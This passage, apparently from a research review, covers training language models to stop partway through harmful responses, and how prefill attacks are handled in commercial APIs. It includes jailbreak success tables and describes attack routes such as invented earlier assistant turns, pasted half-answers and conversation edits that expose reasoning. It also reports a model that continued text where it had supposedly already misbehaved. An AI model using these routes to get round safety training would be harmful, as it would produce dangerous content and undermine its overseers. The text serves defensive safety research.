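Sel, Keshava and colleagues attribute RLBF's lead to reinforcement learning, which they think makes the model more fundamentally robust. But RLBF's lead over BSAFE+, the supervised stage that comes first, is only four of the 300 HEx-PHI requests for each attack. The model already had nearly all of the protection after that stage, in which it learned to delete violations that another model had inserted. Reinforcement learning without backtracking barely helped, so safety rewards alone can't explain the result.

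Altered decoding makes the model more likely to choose a harmful continuation without changing the request, while GCG changes the request. Both attacks are new to the model, but the harmful text they produce still appears in the response, where the model has learned to detect it. The model may therefore not need to recognise the attack itself.

This would also explain why BSAFE+, which never trained on either attack, did so well. Attacks that change how the harmful text looks or keep pushing the model after the deletion are harder to defend against. Sel, Keshava and colleagues report no results for AutoDAN or other elaborate jailbreak prompts, which worked best against reset-trained models.

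### Disguised and rewritten requests

RECAP trains models to recover from unsafe reasoning, but Peng and colleagues also tested it on jailbreaks with no prefill. CodeAttack presents a harmful request as a code-completion task, and ReNeLLM rewrites the request and places it inside a harmless scenario. The researchers did not use CodeAttack, ReNeLLM or GCG in training. WildJailbreak and Fortress are collections of jailbreak prompts. The table shows the share of safe answers from distilled Llama 8B.

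| Attack | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack, string version | 29.8% | 63.1% | 84.8% |
| CodeAttack, list version | 21.9% | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| CodeAttack, stack version | 16.2% | 51.9% | 78.9% |
| ReNeLLM | 27.9% | 61.2% | 84.0% |
| GCG | 30.2% | 71.0% | 88.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Fortress | 60.8% | 68.9% | 86.8% |

RECAP beat ordinary reinforcement learning on every attack. Both used the same training requests, so the difference is good evidence that practice at recovering from bad reasoning also helps against attacks that don't insert any bad reasoning. On the first five attacks, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average from 25.2% to 60.8%, and RECAP raised it to 83.5%. The prefills account for about two-fifths of RECAP's total gain.

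The transfer is incomplete. RECAP gave unsafe answers to 1.3% of requests with prefilled reasoning, but to between 11.2% and 21.1% of the requests in the table. On distilled Qwen 14B, RECAP scored 80.2% on Fortress, only about a point higher than a model fine-tuned on sound safety reasoning (79.1%).

Transfer also took longer to appear than the trained skill. With prefilled reasoning, RECAP came close to perfect safety within the first few hundred updates. On WildJailbreak, RECAP started behind ordinary reinforcement learning and overtook it only later in training. A developer who stopped training once the prefill scores levelled off could miss part of the improvement on WildJailbreak.

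REFLECTOR, which trains a model to mark and correct its mistakes in words, focuses on indirect jailbreaks. Ma and colleagues built its training requests with one such attack, DRA, and removed any that overlapped with the AdvBench test requests. Training did not include three other indirect attacks: PAP, which uses persuasion; DrAttack, which splits the request into fragments; and ReNeLLM. The table shows the share of harmless responses from Llama-3.1-8B.

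| Attack | Before training | Recovery examples | STAIR | REFLECTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRA (in REFLECTOR's training data) | 10.0% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 92.3% |
| PAP | 38.3% | 78.2% | 85.4% | 93.7% |
| ReNeLLM | 42.7% | 72.1% | 77.3% | 97.1% |
| DrAttack | 29.8% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 95.5% |

STAIR trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. Recovery examples, which Qi and colleagues designed mainly for harmful openings, also helped considerably with disguised requests. REFLECTOR did best, but it was apparently the only method here that used disguised requests of any kind in training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reflection from the effect of that training.

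The clearest evidence of transfer comes from an experiment in which Ma and colleagues retrained REFLECTOR with PAP, ReNeLLM or DrAttack in place of DRA, then tested it on DRA. The share of harmless responses was 90.6%, 92.3% and 91.2% respectively, almost the same as when REFLECTOR was trained with DRA. REFLECTOR is therefore unlikely to have just memorised DRA's particular disguise. It could still have learned to refuse disguised requests in general from the start of its response, which would not be course reversal.

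It is less clear how much the reflection contributed. A model trained with reinforcement learning but no supervised examples, and instructed to use the reflection format, responded harmlessly to 87.9% of DRA requests, only 4.4 points below the full method. The researchers also tested a version without the reward for reflection, but three of its five reported scores are identical to those of the model before reinforcement learning. This may be a copying error, so the test is hard to rely on.

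REFLECTOR also worked against attacks that look less like its training data. The share of harmless responses rose from 5% to 90% against AutoDAN-Turbo, which searches automatically for jailbreak strategies, and from 21% to 91% against ActorAttack, which approaches the harmful request over several turns. The ActorAttack test used 100 samples.

REFLECTOR's protection weakened when the prompt contained examples of harmful questions and answers. With four examples, REFLECTOR responded harmlessly 83% of the time and the original model 9%. With 16, the rates were 72% and 0%. Ma and colleagues report that reflection preceded every successful refusal with 16 examples, compared with 85% of refusals with none. They did not report how often the model reflected in the 28% of cases where it failed, so it isn't clear whether it failed to identify the harm or identified it and continued, as Llama often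 did after a reset.

AdvChain offers a closer comparison between learning from corrected mistakes and learning only from sound reasoning. Zhu and colleagues took their harmful requests from STAR-1, the dataset used for one of their baselines, and trained each method on 1,000 examples. The table shows attack success on two sets of jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Test set | Before training | STAR-1 | AdvChain |
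|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | SafeUnlearning | 45.4% | 28.1% | 9.3% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak | 26.0% | 17.3% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | SafeUnlearning | 79.1% | 37.2% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | WildJailbreak | 24.8% | 13.3% | 10.7% |

Training on corrected mistakes helped in all four cases, though only slightly in the last. Other training methods can also produce this kind of transfer. RealSafe-R1, a version of distilled Qwen 7B trained on 15,000 examples of safe reasoning, had lower attack success rates of 8.1% and 4.8%. But it refused 66.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 18.0% for AdvChain. The advantage of training on corrected mistakes here is that it needs less data and causes fewer needless refusals.

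### Kinds of harm

Sel, Keshava and colleagues report how often RLBF prevented middle-filling attacks in each of ten categories. The figures below cover the three models for which they give this breakdown, with the best-protected categories first.

| Category | Llama 3 1B | Llama 3 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Hate speech | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Politics | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
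| Violence | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Toxic content | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Public safety | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Dangerous content | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Illicit drugs | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The rates run from 0.92 to 0.98, so no category stands out as a serious weakness. The differences between categories are probably too small to interpret. Every rate is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests 50 cases per category, so the best and worst scores would differ by only three cases. The breakdown may also use different cases from the main results, because the ten rates for Llama 3 1B imply an average attack success rate of 4.6%, but the main table gives 7%.

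These figures show how evenly the model learned across categories, but they don't measure transfer to new ones. RLBF trains on violations labelled by category and gives the model a control token for each one. The test categories appear to be the same as the training categories.

To measure transfer, researchers would have to remove one category, such as illicit drugs, from every stage of training and then test the model on it. In RLBF, this means removing it from both the inserted violations and the critic's instructions, since the critic would otherwise keep rewarding the model for catching drug-related text. The model would have no control token for the removed category but could still delete the passage under a wrong label, so the test should score the deletion separately from the label.

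No published study of trained course reversal appears to have done this. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) shows what a careful version could look like, though it concerns pruning, which removes selected weights from a model. The researchers chose the weights using harmful requests from one category and tested the pruned model on another. A language model labelled each request with all the categories that applied, and the researchers kept only requests in the first category but not the second. They also checked both the pruning data and the test data for overlap by hand.

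This filtering matters because many requests belong to more than one category. A request about poisoning someone with an illegal drug, for example, concerns both drugs and violence. If it stayed in the training data under "violence", the drug category would not really be new. The pruning study argues that models use a shared mechanism to generate different kinds of harmful responses. If so, a reversal learned on some categories might well carry over to others, but that remains a prediction.

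Testing on a new set of requests is weaker than holding out a category of harm, since two sets can cover the same kinds of harm, but it can still expose uneven protection. In Feng and colleagues' tests without an attack, the reset-trained Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses to 0.4% of AdvBench requests and 22.5% of HarmBench requests. Adding a prefill left the HarmBench rate almost unchanged at 21.3%. The remaining failures therefore seem to come from the requests rather than the prefill, although the results don't show which kinds of harm were responsible.

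Sel, Keshava and colleagues acknowledge that harmful content is hard to define precisely and that RLBF may not cover every violation. A model can't be expected to reverse course on something its trainers never decided was harmful, so a fair test of transfer needs a category that everyone would agree is harmful but that the training data happened to omit.

### Languages

Zhang and colleagues begin their case for resets with two attacks that worked on GPT-4, one using encoded text and the other using languages such as Zulu. They argue that safety training can't cover every language and encoding, so it may be easier for a model to check what it has already written. Their experiments did not test this idea. They kept only English examples in their general training data and evaluated the models on standard English requests.

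Nobody appears to have published a multilingual test of trained course reversal. Peng and colleagues list multilingual and multimodal settings as future work for RECAP and suggest that models' reasoning may be more fragile in those settings. The language of the response could matter more than the language of the request. If a model answers a Zulu request in English, the harmful text will resemble its training examples and the reversal might transfer easily, but if it answers in Zulu, it has to recognise harm in a language in which it never practised reversing.

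*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that in languages with little training data, models represent the harm in a request but fail to act on it. This gives some reason to expect course-reversal training to transfer to these languages, since it would need to connect information the model already has to a response, as it does after an English prefill. The study did not test this kind of training, and it stopped each response after 128 tokens, which would hide any later reversal.

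The study did use a benchmark, MultiJail, that would suit such a test. It contains 315 unsafe English prompts, which native speakers translated into nine other languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. Researchers could train a model to reverse course in English, then compare its reset rate and the safety of its replacement responses across all ten languages.

English scores are a poor guide to attack success in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of ordinary multilingual safety training, reports attack success by language for eight models. Attacks on Apertus-70B succeeded 4.3% of the time in English and 20.6% in Bulgarian. Attacks on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded more often in English (11.9%) than in Dutch (1.2%).

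Low rates can also be misleading when a model barely functions in a language. Apertus-70B got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts, so its Amharic score is based on a smaller, unrepresentative set of responses. A test of course reversal would need to count such breakdowns separately, because a model that repeats itself until its output is cut off has neither answered the request nor reversed course.

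## Prefill features in commercial APIs

Most tests of course reversal have used models that researchers could download. Prefilling a hosted model requires an API that lets the user write the start of the response, and several large providers now block this.

### What developers used prefills for

A request to a chat API contains a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as user or assistant. The last message normally comes from the user, and the model writes the next one. To prefill Claude, a developer ended the list with an unfinished assistant message, and Claude continued from where the message stopped. In an early example from Anthropic, the developer supplied a greeting that stopped just before the speaker's name, and Claude added its own name.

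Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to fix an output format, skip introductory remarks and keep a character consistent in role-play. If the bookshop wants a novel's title and year as a JSON record for its catalogue, it can prefill an opening brace so that the model starts the record without an introduction. The API returns only the continuation, so the shop's software has to put the brace back. For role-play, the developer could prefill the character's name in brackets, which helped Claude stay in character late in a long conversation.

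The bookshop's customers could not do any of this from the shop's chat window, because only the shop, which writes the API requests, could add an assistant message.

### Invented turns and edited reasoning

With a prefill, the model continues a response that has already been started. A developer can also invent an earlier assistant turn, a complete message the model never wrote, and follow it with a new user message. The model then starts a new response, which it can open with a refusal. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues restored many refusals by reinserting the tokens that open an assistant's turn, so a model will probably resist harmful text in a finished turn better than the same text in a prefill. Large numbers of invented turns can still make a model less safe. REFLECTOR, for example, became less safe as the prompt included more examples of harmful questions and answers.

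Edited reasoning is a separate case, in which a developer might change the reasoning a model wrote before an earlier answer, or keep that reasoning and change the conversation around it. Anthropic's 2025 documentation limited prefills to requests without extended thinking, its name for a separate reasoning stage, so customers could use the documented feature to start Claude's answer but not its reasoning.

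### How Anthropic withdrew prefilling

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 without support for prefills, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. A week earlier, it had taken structured outputs out of beta. This feature guarantees that a response follows a format the developer specifies, and enforcing a format had been one of the main uses of prefills.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and all later models don't accept prefills. A request to these models that ends with an assistant message returns a 400 (invalid request) error. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* confirms that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models still accept prefills. Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 4 from its own API, but Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock still offer it.

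The two guides recommend a replacement for each common use.

| Use of the prefill | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|
| Fix the output format | Structured outputs, or a tool with a fixed list of permitted values |
| Skip the introduction | Ask for a direct answer in the system prompt, and remove any leftover introduction afterwards |
| Avoid an unnecessary refusal | Write a clear request in the user message |
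| Continue an interrupted response | Quote the end of the response in a user message and ask the model to go on |
| Repeat a reminder in a long conversation | Put the reminder in the user's turn |

An attacker can still use the replacement for continuing interrupted responses by pasting half of a harmful answer into a user message and asking Claude to finish it. But the pasted text is now part of the request, and Claude has to write the opening of its response itself. Structured outputs give the developer a little more influence, because the developer chooses the field names the response must contain. None of the studies of course reversal discussed so far tested whether choosing these names weakens a refusal.

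Anthropic's stated reason for the change is that most uses no longer need a prefill, because its models have become more intelligent and better at following instructions. It acknowledges that developers used prefills to avoid unnecessary refusals, but says Claude is now better at judging when to refuse. Neither guide mentions attacks as a reason.

OpenAI staff have been more explicit about safety. In a forum thread about GPT-4o, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a staff member wrote that the company had no plans to allow prefills because they got around some of its safety training. Sanders, also at OpenAI, urged Anthropic on the Alignment Forum to disable prefilling and hoped that all the major providers would do the same. A reply, apparently from someone at Anthropic, said that one reason for keeping the feature was that the company thought its Constitutional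 Classifiers, which are separate filters on requests and responses, were robust to prefills. Anthropic may have changed its mind before it withdrew prefilling, but its documentation gives no sign of that.

Anthropic has also removed other controls over the response. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects requests that set the temperature or force the model to call a particular tool. An attacker can still resend a request but can't raise the temperature.

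### Limits on editing around the reasoning

In September 2026, Anthropic restricted what developers can do with Claude's reasoning from earlier turns. The API returns this reasoning in encrypted thinking blocks. Developers can't read the raw text, but they send the blocks back with each new request so that Claude can build on its earlier work.

Under the new rules, the API checks whether anything before a thinking block has changed, including the system prompt, the tool list and every earlier message. If the bookshop rewrote a customer's first question and then sent back the reasoning that followed it, the check would fail. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API then either returns an error or drops the affected blocks and lets Claude answer without them.

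The check began with Claude Fable 5.1, and by default it applies to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same cut-off. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every account, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

Anthropic says this change protects against distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. Its help-centre article *Preserved thinking* describes how a user could edit the conversation before a thinking block and get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Anthropic accepts that developers also have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation, such as summarising old messages or adding reminders, and offers other ways to do these things.

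The check stops a developer from combining Claude's real reasoning with a false history, but the developer can still invent a history that contains no reasoning. Anthropic still allows assistant messages anywhere except at the end of the conversation, and explains how to include a turn written by another company's model.

### Which services accept a prefill

Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, compared several services in 2026. The table combines Do's results with Anthropic's documentation.

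| Service | Models | Does it accept a final assistant message? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4.6 and later | No | Anthropic's documentation, late 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older | Yes | Anthropic's documentation, late 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | No | Forum post, cited by Do in 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Yes, through a proxy | Do's test, 2026 |
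| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | Do's test, 2026 |
| Google Vertex AI | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Do's test, 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B | No | Do's test, 2026 |
| Ollama, vLLM and TGI, which are programs for running downloaded models | Any open-weight model | Yes, by default | Do's survey, 2026 |

Do describes Bedrock as blocking prefills in general, but tested only two models there, and Bedrock may handle other models differently. The survey leaves out the resale service OpenRouter and the APIs that DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot, Alibaba and xAI run themselves. The result for DeepSeek-R1 on Bedrock doesn't show how DeepSeek's own API behaves.

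Claude's restriction on prefilling also applies when other companies serve the model. *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a June 2026 thread on a Google forum, includes the same error message that Anthropic documents. *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message* reports that a Databricks customer got the same error from Claude Opus 4.7. A Databricks employee attributed the error to the company's own proxy and suggested sending prefilled requests directly to Anthropic, but Anthropic's API rejects them too.

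### Do's attack results

Do also measured how often prefills worked, using 14 attack variants designed to make each model write malicious code or reveal its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. The table covers the models whose service accepted the final assistant message.

| Model | Service | Successes in 420 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | 66 | 15.7% |
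| Claude Sonnet 4 | Google Vertex AI | 35 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-hosted | 14 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Self-hosted | 13 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | 6 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | Self-hosted | 3 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft Azure | 2 | 0.5% |

These rates are far lower than those in the survey by Struppek and colleagues, but Do counted every attempt separately instead of pooling several variants per request. The goals also differed, since a leaked system prompt breaches confidentiality but need not contain anything dangerous. Do's figures are therefore poor evidence of whether Gemini or Claude is easier to attack than an open-weight model.

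The study also doesn't report how often the same requests succeeded without a prefill, so some of the rarer successes might have happened anyway. The size of the test is unclear, because 30 prompts for each of two goals, with 14 variants, would make 840 attempts per model, not the 420 reported. The paper refers to 11 models but lists results for only ten, including the three whose service rejected the prefill.

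The two Azure results may not involve true prefills. In one published example, the attacker's text ends partway through a JSON record, and GPT-4o's output starts a new record instead of completing the old one. This would happen if the service treated the attacker's text as a finished turn and opened another. An API can accept a final assistant message without letting the model continue it, so a test should check that the output picks up where the supplied text ends.

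Do's most successful variants overall also placed an invented agreement to cooperate in an earlier assistant turn and then added a prefill. A service that rejects only the prefill still lets an attacker insert the invented agreement. Do reports no results for the invented agreement by itself.

### Prefill tests in Anthropic's system cards

Developers can still prefill their own models internally, even if their public API doesn't allow it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5 was somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. It was also more likely to continue text in which it had supposedly already begun to misbehave on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw this too. Anthropic judged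 the behaviour neither entirely new nor actively dangerous.

Some of the evidence comes from an automated audit in which Anthropic ran about 2,900 sessions per model, based on about 1,450 scenarios. In each session, an investigator model tried to provoke bad behaviour from the model under test. The investigator could write the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results, rewind the conversation and prefill the assistant's turns. Another model then scored the transcript on several dozen measures, including susceptibility to prefills.

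Anthropic used two investigators, Mythos 5 itself and a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained only to be helpful, which the company expected to be especially good at eliciting misuse with harmful prefills. Their results generally agreed.

This design can uncover weaknesses that a fixed list of prefills would miss, because the investigator can adapt its approach. But its scores measure something different from the attack success rates in published studies, because the investigator chooses when to use a prefill and the judge scores prefill susceptibility only in those sessions. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios. The scores also don't show whether a model that continued a prefill later reversed course.

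Most of these tests used Mythos 5 without external safeguards. Fable 5 has the same weights and presumably the same weakness, but separate classifiers check its requests and responses. Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also treated prefills as a risk area.

### What blocking prefills changes

If a provider rejects prefills, prefill attacks through its API never succeed, even if the model would continue every prefill. The check also takes almost no compute.

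Blocking prefills in the API doesn't make the model itself less vulnerable to them. Mythos 5 was more vulnerable to prefills than other recent Claude models, even though its API doesn't accept them. A model can also start a harmful answer without a prefill, for example after a jailbreak, and blocking prefills doesn't help it stop partway through.

Do advises companies that host open-weight models to reject requests that end with an assistant message, because common serving programs don't do so by default. This check protects a company against people who send requests directly to its server, but has no effect on someone who runs their own copy of the model.

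Blocking prefills also makes trained reversal harder for outside researchers to test. Wang and colleagues note that safety studies often rely on prefilling. They used it on Claude Opus 4.5, and Zhang, Estornell and colleagues used it on Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers with ordinary API access can't repeat either experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 or newer models. They can request access to some retired models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, which would presumably still accept prefills, but the results might not apply to current models.

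Researchers without prefill access can put the harmful text in an invented earlier turn, or quote it in a user message and ask the model to continue. Both tests are easier for the model than prefilling because it begins a new response, where its safety training is strongest. A model could therefore pass either test and still fail to stop partway through a response. Only Anthropic and outsiders with special access can test current Claude models with prefilling.
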